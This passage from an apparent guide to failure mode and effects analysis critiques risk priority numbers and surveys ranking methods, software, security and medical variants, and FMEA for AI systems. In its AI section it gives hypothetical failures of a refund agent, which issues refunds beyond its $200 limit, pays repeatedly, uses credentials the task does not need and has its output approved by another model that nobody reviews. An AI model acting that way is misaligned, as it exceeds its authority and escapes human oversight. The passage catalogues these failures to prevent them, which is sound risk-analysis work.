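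But they still finally multiply the three ratings into an RPN. With the new severities, the backup scores 270, the receipts 243 and the faulty configuration 160, so the receipts still rank above the outage. Differences between RPNs are also hard to interpret when a rating scale is uneven. On Kulcsár and colleagues' example occurrence scale, going from 1 to 2 multiplies the probability of failure by 33 and going from 9 to 10 by 1.35, yet both count as one point.

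Maisano and colleagues propose a different method for companies whose experts work at separate sites. Each expert ranks the failures alone, separately for severity, occurrence and detection, and may leave out any they don't know. Two imaginary failures mark the ends of the scale, one with none of the quality being ranked and one with as much of it as anybody can imagine. The method then uses a statistical model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927 to combine the rankings. The model places two failures far apart if nearly all the experts rank them in the same order, and close together if opinions are split. It gives each failure a value and an estimate of that value's uncertainty, which preserves the disagreement that a team average would hide.

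The payment service's finished worksheet isn't enough to produce this ranking, which needs separate rankings from several people. Its distances also measure how well people agree, not how much harm a failure does. Every engineer might rank a failed backup above both an outage and a wrong receipt, but the gap in harm between the backup and the receipt is surely larger. The imaginary failures at the ends of the scale help only if the experts picture roughly the same extremes.

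### Fuzzy and weighted methods

Most academic alternatives to the RPN are more elaborate. *Fuzzy* methods let a rating belong partly to two levels, so a severity of 8 might count as 60% "high" and 40% "very high". The analyst then writes rules such as "if severity is high, occurrence is low and detection is poor, then the priority is high". The software applies every rule that at least partly fits and blends the results into a score.

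Fuzzy logic makes the cutoffs less abrupt than in a table such as Action Priority, where one point can turn a high priority into a medium one. But it requires many rules. Using five words for each of the three ratings already gives 125 combinations, and Ciani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask an expert for hundreds of judgements. They also see a contradiction in using fuzzy logic to make the ratings less subjective and then writing the rules subjectively.

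*Weighted* methods let some ratings count more than others. The payment team might give severity a weight of 0.5, occurrence 0.3 and detection 0.2, and add up the weighted ratings. The scores in the last column use the relabelled detection scale from the RPN discussion, where a 6 means what a 9 did before.

| Failure mode | Weighted score | Score after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| A backup cannot be restored | 7.2 | 6.6 |
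| A faulty configuration goes to all regions at once | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Receipts show wrongly rounded amounts | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| A certificate expires | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Both neighbouring pairs swap places. The weights express how much the team cares about each scale, but they don't turn the levels into measurements.

In other formulas, the problem is harder to see because it lies in the choice of a constant. Ciani and colleagues describe one that multiplies occurrence by detection and by a constant, usually *e* (about 2.72), raised to the power of the severity. With *e*, the formula ranks the payment service's failures in the order backup, configuration, certificate, receipts, which looks right. But the formula's inventors chose *e* because it produces the largest number of different scores, and nobody has found that each step in severity makes a failure 2.72 times as harmful.

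Fuzzy methods usually have the same defect. The analyst draws the curves for "high" and "very high" along an axis from 1 to 10, as if the distances between the numbers were meaningful. If the labels change but the curves stay the same, the scores change.

Researchers are still developing more elaborate ranking methods. Gheytasi, Kianifard and colleagues (2026), in *A fuzzy ZE-number group decision-making framework using BWM and MABAC*, rank possible failures in the laboratory extraction of active compounds from medicinal plants. They describe each expert opinion by its uncertainty, its reliability and the level of agreement in the group. One procedure derives weights from the criteria the experts consider best and worst, and another ranks the failures by their distance from a calculated border. Sample contamination, improper handling, unsuitable extraction conditions and calibration errors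 ranked as the most significant. The researchers describe the framework as more precise. It does record doubt and disagreement, which an RPN leaves out, but recording opinions in more detail doesn't make them more accurate. A reader who disagrees with the final ranking will also find it hard to trace which judgement produced it.

### Evidence that any of this improves decisions

The rankings of the four failures under the different methods can be set side by side, using the same ratings or the invented costs.

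| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| RPN | Backup and receipts level, configuration, certificate |
| SOD code | Configuration, backup, certificate, receipts |
| Action Priority | Backup and configuration high, certificate and receipts medium |
| Risk priority code, equal importances | Configuration, backup and receipts level, certificate |
| Weighted sum | Backup, configuration, receipts, certificate |
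| Expected cost | Backup, configuration, certificate, receipts |

A team with time for two fixes would choose the backup and the configuration whether it used the SOD code, Action Priority, the weighted sum or expected cost. The four methods differ mainly in the order within the top pair and within the bottom pair, which matters much less. For a short worksheet, the choice between them may not be worth debating at length.

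Agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right, and there is very little evidence on whether they are. Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. The studies of RPN replacements described here mostly test other things. Barsalou counted actions, and Kulcsár and colleagues checked whether judgements were consistent. Ciani and colleagues preferred the RPN's order for their railway air conditioner because it seemed the most reasonable, but they did not compare the rankings with later breakdowns on the trains.

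Simple scores can work if somebody makes that comparison. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that simple linear models can beat intuition if people check their predictions against reality. The payment company could keep its rankings for three years, log every incident with its cost, and see which method had put the expensive failures near the top. The result would need careful reading because the team will have fixed the failures it ranked highest, so they should cause few incidents, and the worst failures are too rare to show up in three years. Comparing worksheets from before the fixes with the incident log for the same period would be a fairer test.

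Until someone has done this, the case for a method has to rest on its logic. Expected cost has the soundest logic where a company can estimate the figures to within a factor of about three. Where it can't, a table the team writes for its own scales is probably the best substitute, because people can read it and dispute individual entries. The fuzzy and weighted methods take much more work, and these studies don't show that the extra work leads to better choices.

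### Leaving the failures unranked

A team can also skip the ranking and decide for each row of the worksheet whether to fix the failure now, fix it later or accept it, and write down why. Some software teams work this way. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells risk management software, says in an article on risk matrices that time spent deciding whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping out how accidents could happen and checking that the critical controls are reliable.

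For the payment service, this would take one short meeting. Somebody tries to restore a backup that afternoon, since the test takes little effort and the result might be alarming. The team schedules the staged release for the next month. A programmer corrects the receipts when she next changes that code. The team leaves the certificate alone because of the thirty daily alarms, but checks who receives them.

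The approach gets harder as the worksheet grows. Barsalou notes that an FMEA can have hundreds of rows, and nobody can hold that many in mind and choose fairly among them. A first pass by severity alone would cut the list to a manageable length without any arithmetic. Without scores, the most senior or most persistent person may also get the fixes they want, though scores don't prevent that either, as the haggling over detection ratings shows. A customer or regulator who asks why a known failure stayed in the system will expect an answer. A written reason such as "thirty alarms before expiry, and two people receive them" is better than an RPN of 64, and an engineer can check next year whether it is still true.

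## FMEA for software and IT services

Programs fail for different reasons from machines, which affects both the failures a team should list and how long its ratings stay valid. The payment service's worksheet, however, treats a program that rounds amounts wrongly in the same way as a disk that fills up.

### What changes when the parts are programs

A machine part usually fails because its material changes. Bearings wear, seals dry out, and two bearings from the same batch fail at different times. A program does not age, so an input that makes it fail today would have made it fail on the day of its release, and will do so again whenever it recurs.

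Running spare copies of a program doesn't protect against a fault in its code, because every copy has the same fault. If a disk has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given month, and disks fail independently, the chance that two disks both fail that month is 1 in 10,000. But if a payment service runs on ten servers and its program for renewing yearly subscriptions cannot add a year to 29 February, the program will fail on all ten on that date. An FMEA worksheet can therefore list "another server takes over" as a safeguard against a burnt-out power supply, but not against this fault.

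One change can also alter the failure rates in many rows at once. If the payment team updates the software library that all its programs use to reach the database, every occurrence rating that involves the database becomes out of date, even for programs whose own code has not changed.

Some measures that contain small failures make large ones worse. A *timeout* is the longest a program waits for an answer, and a *retry* is a repeated request after a timeout or an error. Suppose a shop's website calls the payment program, which calls a fraud check, which reads a database, and each caller tries up to three times. If the database stops answering, one click can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to it. Even if the database only slowed down for a minute, retries can keep it overloaded long after the original cause has gone. A team that lists the retry as a control for one lost request therefore needs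 another row in the FMEA table for what happens when every request fails.

Microsoft's *Failure mode analysis for Azure applications* is a catalogue for customers of Azure, its service for renting computers and databases over the internet. The entries describe how a program can detect a failure, how to recover and where to look for the cause. According to the entry for one kind of database, each client program has its own retry rules, so a team that copies the entry into its worksheet still has to find out which rules its own client follows.

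### Functions, interfaces and dependencies

In his lecture slides *System Dependability Evaluation*, Tröger (2014) says that a team can analyse software at the level of its functions, detailed design or code. He reproduces a list of software failure modes that adds several to the military checklist used earlier. A program can stop halfway, as when the payment service charges a card but never writes the record. It can act outside its specification, for example by charging a card for a test order. It can also carry out an incorrect request perfectly, such as a refund for more than the customer paid.

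An *interface* is the point where one program passes data to another. Both programs can work as designed and still interpret the data differently. If a shop sends an amount of 1999 in cents and the payment service reads it as dollars, the customer pays a hundred times too much. According to Tröger, overlooking interfaces is one of the most common FMEA mistakes, because companies concentrate on failures of parts and subsystems.

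A *dependency* is a service that the system needs but usually doesn't control. Its failures can be listed by the kind of answer it gives, as in this example for the bank that approves each charge:

| Answer from the bank | What can happen | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The customer doesn't know whether she has paid | Ask the bank for the status of the charge before trying again |
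| Late answer | The payment service has already sent a second charge | Give each purchase a unique number, so that the bank can recognise the repeat |
| Wrong answer | The bank reports a refused card as approved, and the shop ships the goods | Compare each day's approvals with the money received |
| Repeated answer | The shop receives two confirmations and packs two parcels | Ignore a confirmation whose number has already arrived |

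A missing answer is the easiest of these failures to detect, because a timer is enough. Monitoring can show no problem when a wrong answer arrives quickly and in the right format.

Wrong answers are also easy to leave out of an FMEA. Microsoft's *Failure mode analysis*, its general guide for Azure customers, defines a failure mode as a problem that degrades components or makes them unavailable. It gives eight examples, including regional outages, attacks, wrong settings, operator errors and overload. A team that used only those examples would probably miss the payment service's rounding error, because the program that prints the receipts is available and fast. The guide usefully distinguishes failures to read from failures to write. If the payment database can only be read, customers can still look up old receipts, but no shop can sell anything.

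### Why the ratings go out of date

The occurrence rating for a software fault depends on how often its trigger occurs. Suppose the payment program fails on refunds above $10,000. This may happen once a year while its customers are bookshops, but every day once a car dealer signs up, even though nobody has changed the program.

Testing helps less than teams might expect. If 1 payment in 100 failed, a run of 300 test payments would still finish without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean run of that length rules out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 100. On a car industry scale that Tröger reproduces, an occurrence rating of 3 means 1 failure in 100,000. Supporting that rating with the same confidence would take about 300,000 clean test payments with the same mix of inputs as real ones, and a change to the program could make the result obsolete.

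A system can fail often even if each of its services rarely does. In *Advancing resiliency threat modeling for large distributed systems* (July 2021), Costleigh described how engineers at Azure would point out that their service had had only one outage in two years. He replied that this could also be true of dozens of other services in the same chain. If a payment needs 24 such services and their outages don't overlap, customers see about twelve outages a year. A team that rates each service separately would give all 24 a low occurrence rating.

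Detection ratings change whenever somebody adds an alert, mutes one or sends it to a mailbox that nobody reads. The car industry's detection scale rates a check partly by whether it comes before or after the *design freeze*, the date when engineers stop changing the design, but an online service that releases a new version every day has no such date.

A cash machine example in Tröger's slides shows how much can depend on this rating. These are its four highest scores:

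| Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine jams | No cash | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Heavy network traffic | Cash comes slowly | 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 |
| The machine is out of cash | No cash | 8 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| The power fails during a transaction | No cash | 8 | 2 | 10 | 160 |

The worksheet lists an internal alert for jams but gives jams a detection rating of 10, the same as for failures with no control. The low-cash alert gets a 5. If the jam alert also got a 5, the RPN for a jam would fall to 120, and jams would drop from first place to fourth. Tröger notes that some companies leave out detection and multiply only severity by occurrence, as Subriadi and Najwa did at the Indonesian ministry. With that formula, running out of cash ranks first, at 40, and slow service third, at 21.

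### When somebody causes the failure on purpose

The occurrence rating for an attack, unlike the rating for a worn bearing, depends on the other rows of the worksheet. If the payment company makes its passwords hard to guess, a thief may turn to the password reset page, so the fix lowers one occurrence rating and raises another. An attacker can also look for a failure that the company's alerts would miss, so a high detection rating may make an attack more likely.

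Past frequency is a poor guide to IT risk. In *Risk Management Analysis of Information Technology with Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Virgiawan, Santi and Alfresi (2025) assessed 30 failure modes at an Indonesian palm oil company. Misuse of the printer, the only one on the company's equipment list, ranked first with an RPN of 167.83, and misuse of access rights ranked last with 17.76. The occurrence scale gives a 10 to a daily failure and a 1 to one that happens less than once in three years, so a frequent nuisance can get up to ten times the occurrence score of a theft that nobody has yet committed.

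FMEA can include attacks by treating them as failures. *LPWAN Cyber Security Risk Analysis* (Bouzidi, Amro and colleagues, 2023) does this for a wireless network of small sensors, following the 2018 edition of IEC 60812. It divides the network into its parts and identifies four main failure modes: an attacker takes over a sensor, the device that coordinates the sensors, the gateway to the internet, or the communication between the devices. For each, it examines the existing controls, causes, consequences and possible remedies.

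They explain the RPN but don't calculate it, because its ratings depend on what the network is for. This is reasonable, since losing a sensor in a car park matters less than losing one that controls a furnace. However, the four failure modes they report as the highest risk are the same four main ones they started with. The analysis can help an engineer find countermeasures, such as protection against fake requests to join the network, but it gives little help in deciding what to do first.

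Calling an attack a failure also hides a difference in effects. A broken temperature sensor will often send nothing or the same number all day. An attacker who controls the sensor can make it send believable numbers chosen to do harm.

*Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis* (FMVEA) adds weaknesses and attackers to the ordinary worksheet. For the payment service, the weakness might be a reset page that sends a new password to any address the visitor types in. The attacker is a thief with a stolen list of shops who takes over a shop's account, and the effect is that the shop's income goes to his bank account. A colleague can check whether the weakness exists, who can reach it and what that person would gain, which is easier than estimating how often a thief will try.

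Other security variants keep the usual RPN calculation. Scott and Hardy, in *Influential Article Review*, summarise a cybersecurity FMEA that Asllani, Lari and Lari published in 2018. Analysts assess whether each failure threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, then multiply severity, occurrence and detection to get a "cyber" RPN.

The example is an 18-row table for an imaginary airport. Wireless access and biometric checks have the highest score, 96. "Aircraft" has a severity of 3 and a score of 9, which ties for the lowest. Many rows name a thing, such as "firewall", "hardware" or "data", instead of a failure. This makes the ratings hard to check, because nobody can say how often a failure happens if the table doesn't specify it. Asllani and colleagues called the example a learning exercise and planned to try the method in a real organisation.

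### Medical software

Medical device makers have to manage risk under rules that fit poorly with the RPN. The international standard, ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It doesn't require a detection rating. If a nurse is likely to notice a wrong dose before a pump delivers it, the manufacturer can account for this when estimating the probability of harm.

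OpenRegulatory's *Don't Use Risk Priority Numbers In Your Risk Analysis (ISO 14971)* (2025) argues against using RPNs at all. Oliver Eidel, a consultant, doctor and software engineer, wrote it after somebody proposed adding RPNs to his company's compliance software. Like the critics discussed earlier, he objects to multiplying whole-number ratings. He would instead use probabilities between 0 and 1, including for detection and for the effect of each safety measure.

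The advice is sound, but Eidel goes too far when he says that every number in a risk analysis must lie between 0 and 1. A team can also multiply the number of failures per year by the cost of each failure. He also warns that using RPNs puts a manufacturer's compliance at risk, but he cites no clause of the standard or auditor's decision.

IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical software, includes the requirement that "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." This assumption serves only to choose the software's safety class, from A to C, which determines how strict the development process has to be, not to settle the question of occurrence. The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, points out that manufacturers often overlook this explanation, although it appears next to the requirement.

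Suppose an infusion pump's software could order ten times the right dose, and a separate mechanical limiter blocks doses of that size. To find the safety class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will give the wrong order and asks whether the limiter makes the remaining risk acceptable. This avoids an argument about how likely the fault is. If the manufacturer made the same assumption in an FMEA, every software fault would get a 10 for occurrence, and the occurrence ratings could not be used to rank the faults.

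The current text of IEC 62304 is the 2006 edition as amended in June 2015 by IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015). A German correction, DIN's *Medical device software* (2026), still refers to that text. A draft second edition failed around the end of 2021. According to the Johner Institute's update of July 2026, a new draft drew just under 1,500 comments in 2025, and publication may not come until 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft replaces the three safety classes with two levels, the lower for class A and the higher for B and C. It is therefore too early for manufacturers to plan on the standard either keeping or dropping the assumption about failure.

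### Shorter versions without the product

Several methods for ordinary IT services also start from the assumption that software will fail. The shortest is Roseberry's (2025) *Fast and Easy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FEFMEA)*, which cuts the usual ten steps to four. He uses it where priorities are fairly clear, changes are cheap and the work moves fast.

1. Somebody, preferably the person who built the system, draws it, numbers the parts and explains the drawing to the group.
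2. The group takes one part at a time and writes down everything that might go wrong. Nobody may reject a suggestion at this stage.
3. The group describes each effect roughly. "User data is lost" is precise enough.
4. The group chooses what to fix and in what order, by judgement. It may mark each failure high, medium or low.

Roseberry also uses the list to plan tests. When somebody suggests a failure, a developer often answers that the program already handles it. Roseberry treats this answer as a reason to test, because it shows that the program has a requirement and code meant to meet it. For the payment service, a tester could find the rounding error in a minute by buying two items at $1.05 with a 10% tax. The tax on each item is 10.5 cents, which rounds to 11, so taxing the items separately gives 22 cents, while taxing the total gives 21.

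In the last step, Roseberry asks which effects do the most damage and which failures are most likely. Neither question covers detection, even though the main danger of the payment company's unusable backup is that nobody would notice it. The tests partly make up for this, because he tells testers to look for ways a safeguard might be switched off, bypassed or otherwise useless.

Microsoft's *Measure Twice, Cut Once, With RMA Methodology* (2014) describes an earlier method, *resilience modelling and analysis* (RMA), which the company adapted from FMEA for cloud services. RMA concentrates on the connections between components. A team draws its components and everything they depend on, looks for possible failures in each interaction, rates their impact, and then schedules work to reduce it. Microsoft aimed to limit the harm to customers because it held that nobody can prevent every failure.

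Microsoft's *Reliability series 1 reliability vs resilience* (2014) gives four prompts for finding failure modes, with the initials DIAL: discovery, incorrectness, authentication and limits. At the payment service, a wrong address in a configuration file is a discovery problem, because one program cannot find another. The rounding error falls under incorrectness, the expired certificate under authentication, and a bank's cap of 500 requests a second under limits. The analysis would include the backup that cannot be restored only if somebody had drawn an arrow from the backup to the database, which is easy to forget because no data normally flows that way.

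Microsoft said that teams who had used RMA spent less time dealing with problems in running services, but it gave no figures.

Microsoft's current guide for Azure customers follows a similar sequence. The customer picks an important task, such as signing in and filling a shopping cart, traces it through each component, and records the possible failures, their likelihood and their effects. The sample worksheet uses labels instead of scores. It rates likelihood as "very low", "low" or "medium" and describes the outage as full, partial, external or none. The guide also separates strong dependencies, which the application needs to keep running, from weak ones, whose loss removes only a feature. For instance, customers can still pay if a shop's product recommendations fail.

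The words are easier to discuss than a product of three ratings, but the sample worksheet gives no frequencies for them, so two teams may mean different things by "low". Microsoft also says in the guide that it isn't worth designing remedies for failures that are "very rare in occurrence or detection". This advice is muddled, because a failure that is rarely detected needs a closer look, even though one that rarely occurs can sometimes be left alone.

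Azure's own engineers were stricter about rare failures. Costleigh wrote that they should doubt that a low risk is safe to ignore. In his *premortems*, engineers imagine that their service had an outage while they were on holiday and list the likely causes. For each cause, they record the trigger, the effect on customers and the likelihood. They then plan a permanent fix and ask what would protect customers if the failure happened the next day, and when anybody last tested that protection.

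The teams collect the results in one shared record, because a risk in one service is often a risk in others, and they update it as they learn more. This addresses two of the problems with software ratings, since the record can change along with the software and engineers can see weaknesses that services share. Costleigh admits that the work takes a lot of expensive engineering time. He reports many benefits for critical services but doesn't say how many outages the work prevented.

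### Which versions IT teams use

Despite these methods, the evidence doesn't suggest that IT teams have mostly given up the RPN. Even within Microsoft, people have recommended or used several versions of it.

David Bills, then Microsoft's chief reliability strategist, recommended a full FMEA for cloud services in a series of articles that began in 2013. The last step of his process uses a "risk prioritization number", calculated from severity, frequency and detection, to rank engineering investments. For Xbox certification, Microsoft has used six categories of impact with weighted scores, and a catastrophic problem scores 22. Microsoft says different people can assign problems to the right category fairly consistently.

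In an account of its internal IT, Microsoft says engineers use FMEA before every major release. The department has more than 2,000 service components and has replaced its spreadsheets with a web tool. The engineers mainly try to shorten recovery and pay little attention to disks and processors, whose faults they already understand. Microsoft mentions "quantifying" risk but gives no formula. One manager says outages were common when he started three years earlier and major problems have since become much rarer. Monitoring also improved over that period, so the improvement can't be credited to FMEA alone.

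Published assessments still calculate the RPN, including one by Virgiawan and colleagues (2025). *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2025) also calculates it, for risks to different kinds of health data. The study drew on more than 100 studies, 15 technical standards and 9 collections of incident reports, and experts assigned the ratings.

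| Version | How it ranks failures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Roseberry | Judgement, with optional high, medium and low | Recommendation |
| Microsoft's Azure guide | Likelihood and outage in words | Recommendation |
| Bills | RPN | Recommendation |
| Costleigh's premortems | Impact and likelihood | Company's account of its practice |
| Microsoft's internal IT | No formula given | Company's account of its practice |
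| Virgiawan and colleagues | RPN | Assessment of one company |
| Waseem and colleagues | RPN | Assessment from literature and experts |
| Scott and Hardy's summary | "Cyber" RPN | Imaginary example |

None of these sources reports how many IT teams use each version. The published assessments are also a biased sample, because researchers can report a table of scores as a result, while a company that marks its risks high, medium and low has little reason to publish the worksheet. The claim that IT favours versions without the RPN may be true of large cloud companies, but the evidence for it is advice and a few accounts from one firm.

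One practical reason teams still use the RPN is budgeting. Hayes and colleagues show how a team could choose which defects to repair in the next release of a large military system. They invent 30 defect reports, give each a score and an estimated number of lines of code to change, and limit each release to 3,000 changed lines. For their sample scales, they add weighted ratings instead of multiplying them, but still call the result an RPN.

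If the team takes the defects in order of score, it has room for the first five, which need 2,250 lines and carry about 40% of the total score. The sixth needs 1,000 lines and doesn't fit. If the team skips it and takes the seventh and eighth instead, it uses 2,950 lines and covers about half of the total. The team couldn't do this calculation with high, medium and low labels, but the result is still only as reliable as the scales used to produce the scores.

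Writing out the ratings also helps with audits. Waseem and colleagues calculated their scores in a spreadsheet so that people without technical training could check them. These readers can confirm the multiplication, and if the ratings are written out, they can also find problems in them. In this assessment, data corruption has a detection rating of about 8 because small corruptions often go unnoticed. Data integrity failure, whose description also includes unnoticed corruption, has a detection rating of about 3. After multiplying by the other ratings, data corruption scores 384 and data integrity failure scores 216, so the same damaged record could have a high or a middling priority depending on which row it is assigned to.

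An auditor who received only the two totals could not see this, or tell whether a team had lowered its ratings to stay below a threshold, which Tröger calls a "numbers game".

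## How an FMEA is written for an AI system

For the wrongly rounded receipts, somebody could say what the right total was, and a programmer could find the line of code that caused the error. With AI systems, often neither is possible. At their core is a *learned model*, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary cloud software, where developers write the decision rules into the source code. For a learned model, developers design a network and training derives the rules from data, so no document gives the right output for each input.

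This makes an FMEA harder to write, because the analysis needs a written standard such as the shutdown valve's 15 seconds. Nobody can list the right reply to every email a customer might send, and with such a list a company could answer its customers without a model.

### Defining failure without a specification

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines failure for the whole system and only under stated conditions, which cover its users, its inputs, the tools it calls and the attacks it should withstand. It also counts unacceptable conduct, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy, as failure even if the customer gets the right answer.

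Suppose the payment company offers its shops an AI agent that answers customers' emails. It looks up the shop's refund policy, decides whether the customer is owed money and issues the refund. The company could define failure by writing down:

- *Intended function*: the agent makes the decision that the shop's current policy requires, and cites the right clause.
- *Conditions of use*: emails in English or Spanish, about orders from the past two years, to shops that have uploaded a policy.
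- *Unacceptable conduct*: refunding more than $200 on one order, paying a card that the customer did not use for the purchase, or showing one customer's data to another.

The last item needs the most thought because an agent, unlike a valve, can do things that nobody asked of it. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* lists questions for an FMEA of AI components, including what the component must not do, how it could perform an unintended function, and how somebody could misuse it.

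Pan and colleagues add two rules for models that write out their reasoning. A right answer reached through unsound reasoning counts as a failure, and an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person counts as having succeeded. The first rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may write its reasoning after it has reached its answer. Under the second rule, an agent that handed every email to a person would never be recorded as failing, so the payment company needs another failure mode, "hands over a case it could have decided".

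### Audits, fairness and hospital scans

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) knew of no one who had used FMEA to examine the ethical risks of large AI products. Their paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditors begin the FMEA at the mapping stage and use its list of failures to decide what to test. At the testing stage, they try to provoke those failures and update the FMEA with the results. The document stage exists partly because AI developers often haven't written down their requirements, so the auditors may have to write them.

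Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit with two imaginary clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth. It would fail mostly on people who smile differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The other client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors therefore cannot say how well the tool works until someone decides how to weigh the two errors against each other.

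The audit rates each risk as high, mid or low, based on its severity and likelihood. Auditors estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurs in *adversarial tests*, which use inputs chosen to break the system. These tests are a weak basis for that estimate. If half of forty photos picked to confuse the smile detector do confuse it, the auditors know that it can fail, but not how often it will fail for people in the booth.

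*FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) extends the worksheet to fairness by listing the groups of users that each failure affects. It also builds fairness into the likelihood and severity ratings, and defines fairness as satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. Listing the groups is useful even without that definition. If the refund agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, the error rate could be about 0.5% for most customers and 10% for the one in twenty who write in a second language. A worksheet with one row for "wrong decision" would hide this difference. *TAI-PRM*, a risk management framework for industrial AI, similarly gives the team a table of ethical failure modes to start from.

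Hospitals took the method in a more numerical direction. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, apply the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's procedure to a model that marks organs or tumours on a scan, which a physician then reads. The occurrence scale runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%. They give three causes for a faulty output:

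| Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A model is *non-robust* if small changes in its input can make its output much less accurate. Mercolli and colleagues show this with a model that outlines the liver. It did well on its test images, but its outline became clearly worse after they altered a scan so slightly that a person would hardly notice. A good test score therefore doesn't show that a model is robust.

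They advise assuming the worst about the model and looking for protection elsewhere. In their fault tree, a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it. The hospital can therefore lower the detection rating in a second round by strengthening the physicians' review, without knowing how the model works inside. They add that a hospital should not rely on that review alone.

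Mercolli and colleagues stress that their ratings are only illustrative, but some of them are inconsistent. They give a faulty output from a non-robust model a 3 for occurrence, and they rate the other causes of a faulty output lower. In the rows for the physicians' step, however, they give faulty output a 6 as a cause of misreading. By these ratings, faulty outputs would mislead physicians more often than they occur. Percentages next to the ratings would have made this easy to spot. Mercolli and colleagues also question whether multiplying the three ratings is meaningful.

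### Four levels and no product

Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA has no ratings to multiply. It sorts failures into four levels, shown here with examples for the refund agent.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or a program it relies on | The search tool returns last year's policy |
| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of reading, deciding, acting and checking | The refund program is slow to answer, and the agent repeats the request until it has paid three times |
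| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent does something it has no authority to do | The agent refunds $350 |
| 4. Network and governance | Several agents together, or the people who supervise them | A second model approves whatever the agent writes, and nobody reviews its approvals |

One incident can involve all four levels. The worksheet lists twelve general failure modes, each with its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it, and the controls that would prevent or limit it. For "unsafe actions", the causes include unclear instructions and excessive permissions. The signals include attempts to delete things or to use credentials the task doesn't need. The controls include a gate outside the agent that checks each action, confirmation by a person, and a way to undo the action.

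The column for signals improves on a detection rating. From an entry such as "the refund went to a card the customer did not use", a programmer could build an alarm that week, whereas a D of 7 shows only that the present alarms are poor. However, the worksheet doesn't show which of the twelve to tackle first. For safety violations, Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. Both can be real quantities, but they also warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and an average describes such a mixture badly.

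The three case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier under attack and a simulated vision system, and none is an FMEA of an agent. The table of twelve failure modes is therefore a well-informed checklist, but nobody has yet shown how many of an agent's real failures it would cover.

### An automated radiotherapy planner

The most detailed FMEA among these adaptations covers an automated tool for planning radiotherapy. In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019), Kisling, Johnson and colleagues analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant, which they had developed themselves. A clinic sends it a scan and a prescription, and it returns a complete treatment plan. The 2019 version, for cervical cancer, found the pelvic bones by matching the scan to a set of reference scans rather than with a neural network. But its users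 faced the same problem as users of newer AI tools, because they had to judge a plan that no colleague had drawn.

Three physicists and an oncologist divided the work into 30 steps. The physicists then listed 68 failure modes with 113 causes. Six physicists from four centres in South Africa and Botswana, all possible future users, checked that the list fitted their clinics. The three physicists agreed on ratings for each cause, first without and then with an added set of checks. These checks included repeating a step with a second program that used a different method, comparing the plan with expected values, and asking staff specific questions.

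| | Without the added checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Average RPN | 91 | 68 |
| Highest RPN | 504 | 315 |
| Median detection rating | 5 | 3 |
| Causes with an RPN of 200 or more | 15 | 7 |

In both rounds, the highest-scoring failure was the program mistaking another object on the patient's skin for the markers that show where to aim. A physician approving the plan without a full review scored 300 both times, with a 10 for severity and a 10 for detection. The checks did not lower this score, and the failure moved from fourth place to second.

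The improvement in the table is a forecast. The team assumed that a very effective check would leave 20% of the previously undetected failures undetected, a moderately effective one 50%, and a somewhat effective one 80%. The physicists agreed on these percentages through discussion. The entire fall in RPN comes from these percentages, because the checks changed only the detection rating.

Seven years later, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), who were working on a newer, AI-based prototype of the same tool, tested how well reviewers detect errors. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, five physicists reviewed 20 automated plans for prostate cancer. Five of the plans contained planted errors that mimicked a user typing in the wrong prescription or the wrong margin (the border around the target that allows for movement). The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions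 and never questioned a correct one.

The physicists did much worse at catching margin errors. Two did not check margins and missed every error. The other three found every error but also flagged many correct plans, in one case 87% of them. Neither adding "non-standard margin" to a structure's label nor providing a reference outline for comparison helped. With the wrong margins, the dose that reached 98% of the correctly drawn prostate target fell from a median of 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required minimum of 57.

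A failure that two in five reviewers miss altogether belongs in the worst detection class on the hospital scale, which starts at 20% undetected. Five physicists from one institution are too few to establish the miss rate, but their results show that a team should not assume it is low. The study also shows that the detection rating ignores false alarms. A reviewer who flags nearly every plan misses nothing and would earn a 1, although her colleagues would soon stop reading her warnings. A worksheet for an AI system should therefore record false alarms as well as missed errors.

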